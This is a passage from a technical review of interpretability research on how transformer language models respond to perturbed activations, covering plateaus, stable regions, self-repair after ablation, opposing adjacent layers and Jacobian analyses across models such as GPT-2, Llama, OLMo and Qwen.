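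The shape of the second curve is not enough to determine this. Dividing by d(1) removes information about how much the output changed in total, so a small, steady change inside one region looks the same as a large, steady change in a model with no regions.

A broader test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, though this levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight. Training therefore creates the contrast between flat and steep stretches, even if every continuous network has plateaus in Nonaka's sense.

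A steeper median curve could mean that more pairs have a boundary between them, that the boundaries are sharper, or only that the jumps occur at more similar values of α. The steepest slope for each pair, measured separately, also increased with model size and training, which rules out the last explanation. Maps of two-dimensional slices through the activations of OLMo-7B show smooth gradients early in training and distinct patches later, some of which seem to have split from a larger patch.

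It is less clear whether these regions correspond to meaning. Janiak and colleagues say they do, citing the pairs of book passages whose curves were straightest or most sharply bent. A straight line would have a maximum slope of 1. The pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 all ended in the same token, and those above 10 ended in different tokens. But some of the low-slope pairs share nothing else. For example, one passage ends with "struck up 'Jockey to the" and its partner with "barely paid the". After a single layer, an activation probably still consists largely of information about its own token, so the regions may reflect the last token more than the meaning of the passage. Token identity can't be the whole explanation, though, because "mist" and "dust" are different tokens.

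Janiak and colleagues also compared stable regions with polytopes. A network built from simple on-off units divides its input space into flat-sided cells called polytopes and acts as a linear function inside each one. Crossing between neighboring cells switches a unit on or off. Between two texts, they usually saw a single jump in the output, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign. They counted only one layer and compared only the two endpoints, so the true number of crossings is higher. A stable region must therefore contain a great many polytopes, but this count doesn't give its absolute size.

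### Newer models

The 2024 experiments used small models. Shinkle and Heimersheim's 2025 study again used the GPT-2 family, to trace the flattening to particular layers. The evidence from newer models dates from 2026.

| Work | Models | Change to the activation | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Mendel | GPT-2 small | rotation and addition | KL divergence, distance after the last layer |
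| Janiak and colleagues | Qwen2 0.5B to 7B, OLMo 1B and 7B | interpolation between texts | distance after the last layer |
| Shinkle and Heimersheim | GPT-2 Large | interpolation between texts | relative distance to both endpoints |
| *Finding features in transformers* | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 1.7B | rotation and addition | mainly distance at the second-to-last layer |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | the same three, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B, Yi 1.5 9B | rotation and addition | mainly distance at the second-to-last layer |
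| Finlayson and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B | rotation through a full circle | how fast the output moves per unit of angle |

In *Finding features in transformers*, random directions produced long plateaus in all three models. Plateaus were much shorter in directions that represented a concept, such as the average difference between English and Mandarin text. In the comments on that post, the researchers report that rotating about 20 degrees toward Mandarin was enough to make around 80% of Qwen 3's output tokens Mandarin. Plateau length therefore depends on the direction as well as the model, so the 40 degrees measured in GPT-2 small isn't a general constant.

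The measured width of a plateau also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim define a plateau-breaking angle as the rotation at which the median response over 30 short prompts passes a threshold. They compare directions in pairs and set the threshold at half the maximum response of the weaker direction. The response has already started rising by that angle, so the angle overstates the plateau's width. They first tried a single threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

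Janiak and colleagues mention similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but don't say which Gemma model they tried. Both *Finding features in transformers* and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured clear plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The two findings may not conflict, because the 2026 experiments used rotation instead of interpolation and stopped one layer before the end, on the grounds that the final layer behaves atypically. Repeating the interpolation experiment in Gemma-2-9B would settle whether they conflict.

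Finlayson and colleagues continued the rotation through a full circle and recorded the speed of the output, meaning how far it moved for each small change of angle. Speed was low around natural activations and peaked at about 90 degrees on either side. But it was also low around synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance, so flatness at a single point did not distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones, although it had in the original comparison with random activations in GPT-2 small. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Finlayson and colleagues studied larger models, usually followed the activations through one or a few middle layers instead of almost the whole network, and removed the preceding text in many runs.

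Natural and synthetic activations differed clearly when the circle passed through two activations at once. The speed rose to a peak, or barrier, between two natural activations, but generally not between two synthetic ones. A randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair between 94% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic vector. So the boundaries between natural activations are better evidence of learned structure than the plateau around each one.

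*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) gives cruder evidence of the same tolerance. The experimenters set random parts of the activations to zero or added random noise, and the models answered simple questions perfectly until the disturbance passed some threshold. This evidence is cruder because accuracy on easy questions can stay at 100% while the probabilities the models assign to the answers shift considerably.

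### A flaw in the comparison of directions

Heimersheim and Mendel had also reported that GPT-2 small was more sensitive to pushes toward another real activation than to pushes toward a random one. They hoped that sensitivity could reveal the directions the model uses for its features. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with this comparison. Moving a fraction α of the way from an activation x to a target t gives

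x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt

so the push removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. The removal could easily have a larger effect than the addition.

Lee and Heimersheim replaced t − x with the difference between two other activations, so the push no longer subtracts x. They tested this in the middle of GPT-2 small on about two million tokens. These pushes changed the output less than pushes along t − x, and the results were nearly the same whether the two activations were real or random with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result about directions.

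The correction may not account for all of the original gap. Both of the old directions involved subtracting x, so it isn't clear why the subtraction would have affected one more than the other. Under rotation, only the part of a direction perpendicular to x matters, so subtracting x from the target doesn't change the path. Yet Heimersheim and Mendel saw the gap under rotation too. The 2026 studies avoid the problem by using differences between other activations as their random directions, and they still find that concept directions end the plateau earlier.

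Even so, the plateau remains. Lee and Heimersheim also found that their curves began with a flat stretch, although they measured it mainly with KL divergence, which exaggerates flatness.

### Activations built from sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a short sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the f's are weights, nearly all zero. The SAE is trained to rebuild x accurately with few nonzero weights. Heimersheim and Mendel give rough figures of 100 active directions out of 20,000. Researchers hope that each direction, called an SAE feature or latent, stands for one concept that the model uses.

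If that were a complete account, an activation assembled from such features should behave like a real one. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. They took a real activation and swapped each of its active features for another that was active about equally often, keeping the weights. In a more careful version, they also copied the angles between the strongest feature and the rest. They then pushed real, random and assembled activations toward random targets, 1,000 times for each type, and recorded when the distance after the last layer passed 20.

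Real activations tolerated the largest pushes. The carefully assembled activations tolerated pushes about as large as random vectors did, and the simpler ones tolerated less. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction explained little of the difference. As targets, however, the carefully assembled activations were similar to real ones. Pushes toward them caused the steepest change after about 22 units of distance, compared with 21 for real targets and 26 for random ones.

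Either real activations combine their features in ways that frequency and angle don't capture, or SAE features aren't the units the model computes with. *Finding features in transformers* favours the second view, because pushes along SAE features had about as little effect as pushes in random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found weak evidence, in an exponent that describes how two pushes combine, that the model treats the most active SAE features differently. In either case, a new activation composed from SAE features to edit a model may not be as stable as a natural one.

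### Plateaus and the four tests

A plateau is weak evidence of contraction. Plateau curves usually don't show how the final distance compares with the size of the original push, so a plateau in late-layer distance by itself shows only a low-expansion basin. A plateau in KL divergence shows even less, because predictions can stay the same while activations move.

A plateau also doesn't establish whether an activation returns after being displaced. Researchers usually measure the curve at a single late layer, where a push that shrank steadily, one that grew and then shrank, and one that never grew could all give the same reading. Telling these cases apart requires measurements at each layer in between. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, whose work aims to detect error correction, acknowledge that plateaus "might not be signatures of error correction at all".

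Interpolation comes closest to testing for separate end states. If late-layer distance shows two flat stretches with a jump between them, that suggests two groups of final activations with few in between, and Finlayson and colleagues' barriers suggest the same. But d(α) measures distance from only one endpoint, so outputs beyond the jump could all be equally far from the first text's output and still be far from one another. Shinkle and Heimersheim reduce this problem by dividing the distance to one endpoint by the sum of the distances to both, though they note that two outputs with the same score can still be far apart. Measuring the distances between neighbouring points on the path would show whether the outputs cluster.

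These experiments do not measure whether an activation persists under further updates. A stable region exists only relative to the layers that remain after the push, as Nishikawa and colleagues stress for their output-based regions. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the jump was still there but smoother. The same pair of texts can thus have a sharp boundary between them at one layer and a blurred one a few layers later, because fewer layers remain to sharpen it.

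## Which parts of a transformer flatten perturbations

Janiak and colleagues saw a smoother jump when they inserted a change later in the model, which suggests that a plateau builds up over many layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested this in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and then looked for the component responsible. They used the interpolation procedure described earlier and measured

relative distance = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

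Here x is the activation at a later layer during an interpolated run, and A and B are the activations at that layer in the runs on the first and second original texts. The value is 0 when x matches A and 1 when x matches B.

### Plateaus sharpen with depth

Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated between activations at one early layer and recorded the relative distance after each later layer. Every layer made the flat stretches flatter and the boundary between them sharper. They then recorded only at the last layer and varied the layer at which they interpolated. The earlier they interpolated, the sharper the final curve was.

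Neither result shows whether the flattening depends on the number of layers or mainly on a few special ones. A further experiment fixed the number of layers between insertion and recording and moved this window through the model. Longer windows gave sharper plateaus wherever they started. Early layers had a stronger effect than late ones, but plateaus still formed in windows near the end of the model. Nearly all of GPT-2 Large's layers therefore seem to contribute a little to sorting activations into regions, and the sorting doesn't happen at one particular layer.

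### MLPs, attention and LayerNorm

To test whether attention blocks or MLPs flatten perturbations, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one kind of block at a time. At every layer, they replaced the block's output with its average over all the interpolation steps, so the output no longer varied with the perturbation. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention had little effect on the curves.

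The more informative run, with attention frozen, shows that MLPs can produce plateaus with almost no contribution from attention. With the MLPs frozen, the only things that vary along the path are the inserted activation, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and what attention adds to it. The curve should therefore be close to the original interpolation unless attention has a substantial effect, which it didn't in this model.

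LayerNorm might also flatten perturbations, because it is nonlinear and rescales each activation to a standard size before it enters a block. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment in a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation, and the curves were almost identical. However, the replacement required further training, so the MLPs may have learned to do something that LayerNorm did before. In the normal model, the residual stream vector becomes shorter near a plateau boundary. A perturbation of fixed size rotates a short vector more than a long one, so LayerNorm could make the boundary sharper without being necessary for it.

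These results weaken the idea that attention's Hopfield-like update causes plateaus. The idea was reasonable, because softmax can produce a plateau by itself, as it did in the two-pattern example. In a comment under the post, Shinkle shows the same thing with an artificial attention head. The head's output had a clear plateau when Shinkle interpolated between a vector that matched the third token and one that matched the sixth. Attention could have produced plateaus this way in GPT-2 Large, but the model's plateaus come from somewhere else.

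However, the test changes the activation only at the last token, so everything the model computes for the earlier tokens stays the same. In Hopfield terms, it changes the state and leaves nearly all the stored patterns alone. That is a fair test of whether attention pulls a displaced state toward a stored pattern. But steering usually changes every token, which alters the keys and values as well as the queries, and attention could matter more then. Some prompts, such as "The house was big", also give each head only a handful of tokens to attend to, including the one being tested.

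### How the MLPs' effects multiply

To study the MLPs, Shinkle and Heimersheim measured the distance between activations at neighbouring interpolation steps and found that it rose sharply at the boundary. They also computed each MLP's Jacobian at every step. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, peaked in the same place. Each MLP thus responds strongly to small changes near the boundary and weakly elsewhere, and these effects roughly multiply across layers.

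A model with one number in its residual stream shows how this works. Let the first text be at u = −1, the second at u = 1 and the boundary at 0. In every layer, the MLP adds

- u, if u is between −0.5 and 0.5
- 0.5, if u is larger
- −0.5, if u is smaller

The MLP's slope is 1 near the boundary and 0 elsewhere. The residual connection adds 1, so the whole layer has a slope of 2 near the boundary and 1 elsewhere. Two states at −0.01 and 0.01 start 0.02 apart, and six layers multiply that gap by 2⁶ = 64, to 1.28. Two states at 0.5 and 1 stay 0.5 apart, because a slope of 1 leaves the gap unchanged.

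The relative distances develop as follows:

| Starting u | At the start | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The line that was straight at the start now has two flat stretches with a steep part between them, which each layer has made a little steeper. As in the measurements, the peak in the Jacobian becomes narrower in later layers. States near the boundary soon move away from it, so fewer and fewer interpolation steps are close enough to trigger the strong response.

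As in the residual version of the two-pattern example, though, no two states have moved closer together. The gaps inside each plateau look smaller only because the distance between the two endpoints grew from 2 to 8.

The layers shrink a disturbance only if the MLP's slope is negative. If the slope were −0.5 inside a plateau, each layer would halve the gap between two states, and six layers would reduce it to 1/64 of its size. The Frobenius norm would be the same for a slope of +0.5, because it ignores signs. The norms therefore don't show whether the plateaus in GPT-2 Large are basins of attraction.

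Another weakness of the norm, which Shinkle and Heimersheim acknowledge, is that it combines the MLP's response to changes in all directions, although the interpolation moves in only one direction at a time. The response along the interpolation path would be a better measure.

They also counted how many MLP units switched on or off along the path. GPT-2's nonlinear units change gradually, so they treated a unit as on when its output was positive. Per unit of distance, more units switched at the plateau boundary than elsewhere. The increase was moderate, fairly consistent across layers, and absent for texts without a plateau. So a boundary may be a place where many units switch close together, each bending the response slightly. The post also cites earlier work in which classifiers expanded the space around their decision boundaries. This would make plateaus a fairly ordinary result of training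 a network to tell things apart.

If MLPs alone can produce plateaus, plateaus should also form in networks without attention. Nonaka has proposed testing this in small residual networks, partly to see whether repeated MLP updates push an activation toward a nearby real one. Nonaka treats the idea of such a push as speculation.

### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

Contraction requires layers to write against a disturbance. There is good evidence that many models' layers write against one another in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) computed what each layer's attention and MLP together add to the residual stream for about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They then measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors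 at right angles and −1 for opposites.

In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average cosine for adjacent layers was about −0.2. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other. For example, if one layer adds (10, 0), the next might add (−2, 9.8), which has the same length and a cosine of −0.2 with the first. The second layer cancels 2 of the 10 units, and most of its output is at right angles to the first layer's.

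A cosine of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 dimensions, because the cosine between random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of only about 0.016. Real contributions use fewer dimensions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent layers on different tokens of real text. Those cosines averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The opposition occurs mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers.

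Training produces it. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread. Janiak and colleagues found that plateau boundaries in the same model also sharpen during training, but much else changes in that period, so the shared timing doesn't show that the two are linked.

How often layers oppose each other also depends on the token. Patrawala and colleagues counted the pairs of adjacent layers with a cosine below −0.1. Of the 31 adjacent pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 met this threshold for a line break and 7.6 for "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation had high counts, while the marker that opens a text had none. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one opposing pair. The researchers suggest that tokens that depend more on context need more correction.

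Within a layer, most of the opposition seems to come from the MLPs. Their contributions opposed those of the previous MLP and the preceding attention block. Attention blocks also opposed earlier MLPs, but they reinforced one another.

### What a layer does when the previous one changes

Opposing vectors could have a common cause, such as the token itself. To test for a direct connection, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, a, and watched the next layer. Its input became

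x + (1 + α) a

where x is the residual stream before a was added, and α runs from −1, which removes a, to 1, which doubles it. As α rose, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against a, and the relationship was close to linear. When they removed a entirely, the next layer's output often pointed along a, as if to fill in part of what was missing. This effect was strongest in early layers. When α went above about 2, the opposition began to weaken, which matters for choosing a steering strength.

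This measurement is closer to a test of error correction than a plateau is, because it measures what a layer writes in response to a disturbance. But a cosine gives only the direction of the response, not its size. If the next layer writes very little, its output can point strongly against the vector *a* and still remove almost none of it.

The Jacobian gives an estimate of how much the next layer shrinks or amplifies a disturbance. Let J be the Jacobian of what that layer adds, excluding the residual connection. A small disturbance d then becomes roughly d + J d. Patrawala and colleagues averaged J with its transpose to get a symmetric matrix, which has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. They read an eigenvalue of −1 as complete removal of a disturbance along the corresponding eigenvector, 0 as no effect and 0.5 as growth by half.

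They examined 50 cases in which adjacent layers opposed each other and 50 in which they didn't. In each case, they looked at the 50 eigenvectors that made up the largest parts of the previous layer's contribution. Where the layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5. In the other cases, they had a single peak at 0. So an opposing layer cancels some parts of what the previous layer wrote and strengthens others, rather than reducing all of it.

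An eigenvalue of −1 in the symmetric matrix doesn't guarantee that a disturbance disappears, though. Suppose a layer responds to a disturbance (x, y) by adding

(−x − 2y, 2x − y)

Both eigenvalues of the symmetric version of this Jacobian are −1. But adding the response to the disturbance gives (−2y, 2x), so the layer removes the disturbance along its original direction and leaves one twice as long at right angles to it. Measuring the length of d + J d would show whether this happens. The 50 eigenvectors also account for only a little over 15% of the variance in the previous layer's contribution, so the histogram leaves out the directions that contain most of that contribution.

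### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the wrong ones. In the number 1,808,202, a layer processing the token "202" might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would cancel the ones that don't fit. This would explain why the correction is selective and why it becomes more frequent as the context grows. They say they did not test this explanation. A test would have to identify the features that a layer cancels and check whether they are wrong for the text.

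They also considered a simpler explanation, but it fits the evidence less well. Normalization hides the length of the residual stream, so a layer lacks the information to scale its contribution and might write too much, leaving the next layer to remove some of it. But the opposition persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize each block's output and so make its size more predictable. Correcting an overshoot would also require a uniform reduction, while the eigenvalues suggest a more selective one.

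The propose-and-reject account can't explain plateaus in general, even if it is right. Phi and GPT-2 are the two families in which adjacent layers don't oppose each other, yet GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Large both have clear plateaus. The opposition might still widen plateaus in Llama or Gemma. Researchers could check by comparing blocks of layers where the opposition is strong with blocks where it is weak.

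Its absence from GPT-2 doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks error correction, either. The average cosine describes the normal contributions of undisturbed layers, and a layer could oppose an unusual disturbance without opposing those contributions.

### Repair after a component is removed

Earlier experiments disturbed models through ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Other components often compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced one attention block's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later block raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred next token.

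When the experimenters disabled attention in one layer, a later attention block often raised the preferred token's score more than before. For example, disabling attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

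The MLP effect can occur without the MLP detecting any damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a component that adds x to a token's score and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If the experimenter removes the first component, the second one's response disappears too, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The later component would also cancel 70% of anything an experimenter added in the same direction, as long as its response stayed proportional. McGrath and colleagues call MLPs that respond this way erasure MLPs. Lad and colleagues (2025), in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, likewise propose that the final stage of a model's processing suppresses irrelevant features.

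Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. The compensation for a missing head was partial and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the removal, so the prediction improved. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often did much of the compensating, but which neurons did so depended on the prompt.

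Part of the compensation came from the final LayerNorm. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose one head supplies 0.5 of a token's score of 20, and removing it makes the remaining score 2% larger. The score becomes 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89, a drop of 0.11 instead of 0.5. Nearly 80% of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no later component reacted. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm could explain possibly 30% of self-repair. They warn that other cases may also be side effects of putting a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

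Self-repair is therefore weak evidence for basins of attraction, especially because these studies measure the score of one token instead of the residual stream. In addition, a later attention block that compensates may be getting its information from unperturbed tokens. The plateaus in GPT-2 Large, by contrast, form even with attention frozen.

The cause of self-repair is unsettled. One suggested cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might make it robust to damage. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer refines an estimate of the answer built up by earlier layers. On this view, if one head doesn't do a job, a later head that is capable of it does it instead. They also give evidence against this view, including some important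 heads that other components don't seem to replace.

### Jacobians of whole models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian of every layer, including the residual connection, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. When they averaged each layer's Jacobians over the passages, about 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. A complex pair means that the layer rotates a disturbance in some plane while stretching or shrinking it, so rotation is hard to ignore when judging whether a layer corrects disturbances. However, the percentage isn't strong evidence of a learned mechanism, because a random matrix of this size would have about 99% complex eigenvalues.

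In the middle layers of Llama, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1. The rest describe shrinkage, but eigenvalues predict the effect of applying the same matrix many times, so a perturbation can still grow at first. In the system described earlier, a push grew to four times its size before it faded, even though no eigenvalue was above 0.5. Fernando and Guitchounts find that Llama's early and middle layers have a strong tendency toward this kind of temporary growth. Late layers behave more simply, mostly because they change the residual stream less and pass more of it on unchanged.

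They also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and measured the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of a perturbation's effect. In Llama, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Gemma's fell to 5.9. OLMo's was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the bottleneck is largely learned. The rank fell most steeply in the early layers, which fits the stronger effect of early layers on plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

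Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as only about seven directions surviving the pass through Llama. But effective rank measures how much a system amplifies some directions relative to others, so a low rank can mean that a few directions grow a lot, that the others shrink, or both. For example, a system that multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves another unchanged has an effective rank of 1.06, even though neither direction shrinks.

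Layers may not multiply each other's effects. If one layer doubles disturbances in one direction and the next doubles them in another, no disturbance grows fourfold. The study found that in Llama, the directions one layer wrote to most strongly matched those the next layer was most sensitive to about as often as chance would predict. Multiplying the sizes of the Jacobians would therefore overstate the growth of a typical disturbance. But the study computed these Jacobians on activations from real text, and successive layers may line up better at a plateau boundary.

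The calculation also leaves out most of what attention does. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on the last token without the rest of the passage. With only one token to attend to, a head always gives it a weight of 1, so a disturbance can't change the attention weights. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead, in four other models on 96 real prompts. The strongest responses of these Jacobians fall off approximately as a power law. A few directions dominate here too, but the decline is gradual, so there may be no natural cutoff at seven or any other number.

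The bottleneck could explain why random pushes affect models so little. If only seven of Llama's 4,096 dimensions mattered, a random push would typically have about 4% of its length in them, while a push along a direction the model uses could lie almost entirely within them. This would explain a weak response, but not a plateau followed by a jump, which must come from how the Jacobian changes between activations.

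## Whether layers pull displaced states back

A Jacobian describes the response around one activation, so finding a basin requires comparing responses at many activations. Finlayson and colleagues moved an activation around a circle and tracked the output of a few layers. They found that natural activations lie in regions that the layers stretch less than the surrounding space, with barriers between these regions. Whether the layers also return a displaced state to its region is harder to establish.

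### The circular probe

The probe continues the rotation described earlier through a full circle, so every point has the same norm as the starting activation, x. Finlayson and colleagues first tried straight lines, but points far along a line have very large norms. In models that normalise each block's input, the layers add nearly the same vector at all of these points, so the response is uninformative.

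Each point passes through a block of one or more layers, and the outputs form a closed curve. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Speed is the distance the output moves per unit of angle.

If the block changed nothing, norm growth would be 1 and the speed would equal |x| everywhere on the circle. Speed divided by |x| is therefore the factor by which the block stretches the circle at each point. Suppose |x| is 10, and the speed is 12 at the activation and 40 at 90 degrees. A map of speed would show a deep valley at the activation, even though the block moves nearby points 20% further apart. If the norm also grows by 50%, the angle between those points shrinks by at least 20%, because 1.2/1.5 is 0.8. Finlayson and colleagues mainly compare speeds at different angles, so their maps show only low-expansion basins.

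### Barriers between natural activations

Speed is also low around synthetic activations, so comparing pairs of activations gives stronger evidence. Finlayson and colleagues scale two activations to the same norm, draw the circle through them, and find the lowest speed near each. The barrier is the rise in speed between these two low points. It is zero if both activations share a single low point.

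Natural pairs nearly always had a higher barrier than synthetic pairs. The table gives the probability of this for each model, called the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test used 128 natural pairs. "Gaussian" synthetic activations match the mean and covariance of real ones, and "shuffled" ones take each coordinate from a different real activation.

| Model | AUROC against Gaussian pairs | AUROC against shuffled pairs |
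|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

Two activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same average and spread as real activations usually share a basin, so matching those statistics isn't enough to produce a barrier. The layers separate real activations by some finer structure. This is relevant to the test for separate end states, but in Llama the barriers come from only four layers, 16 to 19. Activations could begin to sort into groups over so few layers and still merge later.

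Finlayson and colleagues also mapped spheres that each passed through three natural activations. Each activation had its own low-expansion patch, and the patches were packed into one hemisphere. Some of that packing is expected, because natural activations have a nonzero average and so tend to lie on the same side of the origin.

It is unclear how many basins there are. If a barrier separates nearly every random pair of activations, there could be almost as many basins as distinct activations, unlike in a Hopfield network, where many starting states lead to a few stored patterns. But along directions that separate languages, activations from many different tokens share one basin per language, so the count depends on which directions the probe covers. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different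 contexts.

### Norm growth and the drift of synthetic activations

Norm growth separates individual natural activations from synthetic ones. Around a natural activation, the norm grows modestly, with regions of much higher growth further round the circle. The activation often sits on a small bump inside the low-growth region, and synthetic activations mostly lack this bump. At the best layer in each model, a simple threshold on norm growth separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. In layers near the end of Llama and Qwen, the threshold performed close to chance.

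Synthetic activations get shorter at many layers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an unrelated update would be nearly at right angles to the activation and make it longer. For example, adding (0, 5) to (10, 0) gives a vector of length 11.2, while adding (−3, 4), which is just as long, gives (7, 4), of length 8.1. The layers must therefore be adding updates that point partly in the opposite direction to the synthetic activation. Error correction requires this kind of cancellation, but the same update can also add a new displacement, like the 4 in this example.

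Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations at various layers of Llama and measured their norm growth at every later layer. The growth gradually approached the natural rate. When they repeated the circular probe at each layer from 13 to 28, a random vector with a natural norm moved into a low-growth region almost at once. A shuffled activation took longer, but eventually reached a small bump like those around natural activations. They interpret this as the model moving synthetic activations to more natural parts of the space.

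Dilution could produce the same trend. Suppose a synthetic activation has length 10, and later layers add a total of 30 units of ordinary updates at right angles to it. The sum has length 31.6, of which the synthetic part is under a third. Norm growth might well look normal by then, even though all 10 units are still present. The shortening shows that dilution isn't the full explanation, but two distant activations can have the same norm growth. Measuring how much of the inserted vector remains at each layer would show whether later layers remove it or only dilute it.

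The drift is also hard to treat as a return after displacement, because a synthetic activation, unlike a displaced one, has no undisturbed run to compare it with. It can at most enter the region that natural activations occupy.

Many of these probes also removed the preceding text, leaving only the start-of-text marker and the token under study. The advantage is that later layers can't repair the activation by copying information from undisturbed tokens, so any correction has to come from the token's own residual stream, mostly through the MLPs. But the model doesn't normally process an activation from the middle of a document without the text before it. Finlayson and colleagues found similar norm-growth profiles with the text restored, which makes it less likely that those profiles are artifacts of removing it.

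On the four tests, the barriers are good evidence of separate regions, and the drift is indirect evidence that displaced states return. Contraction has been shown only relative to the surroundings. Persistence is untested because no probe applies the same layers repeatedly.

### Trajectories in two dimensions

Fernando and Guitchounts followed displaced states more directly in *Transformer Dynamics*. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations before every attention block and every MLP, 64 places in all, and found the two directions in which the activations varied most. Then they ran one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", and replaced its activation with points from a grid, typically 10 by 10, in the plane of those two directions.

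States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 stayed closest to the undisturbed path. States moved at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and those moved at layer 31 did even worse, although a state moved at the last of 32 layers has little chance to recover. These results fit attractor-like behaviour in the middle of the model better than in the lower layers, where the paper's abstract places it.

The replacement moves a state within the plane and also sets everything outside the plane to the average over the whole dataset, so even a grid point exactly on the original path has lost nearly all the information specific to the prompt. The two-dimensional picture can't show whether the later layers restore any of it. Because of this, and because the experiment used only one prompt, it is weak evidence that layers pull displaced states back.

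The same study reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream follow "unstable periodic orbits". Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change from layer to layer. The curves made 10.7 turns on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. However, any quantity that goes up and down tends to trace loops in such a plot, because the curve moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. The loops show that the coordinates fluctuate in an ordered way, but a disturbed coordinate might not return to its loop.

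### Learned facts as basins

Hopfield's network stored memories as attractors. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) propose in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* that a language model stores facts in a similar way. On their account, the model hallucinates, or gives a confident false answer, when asked about a fact that has no basin.

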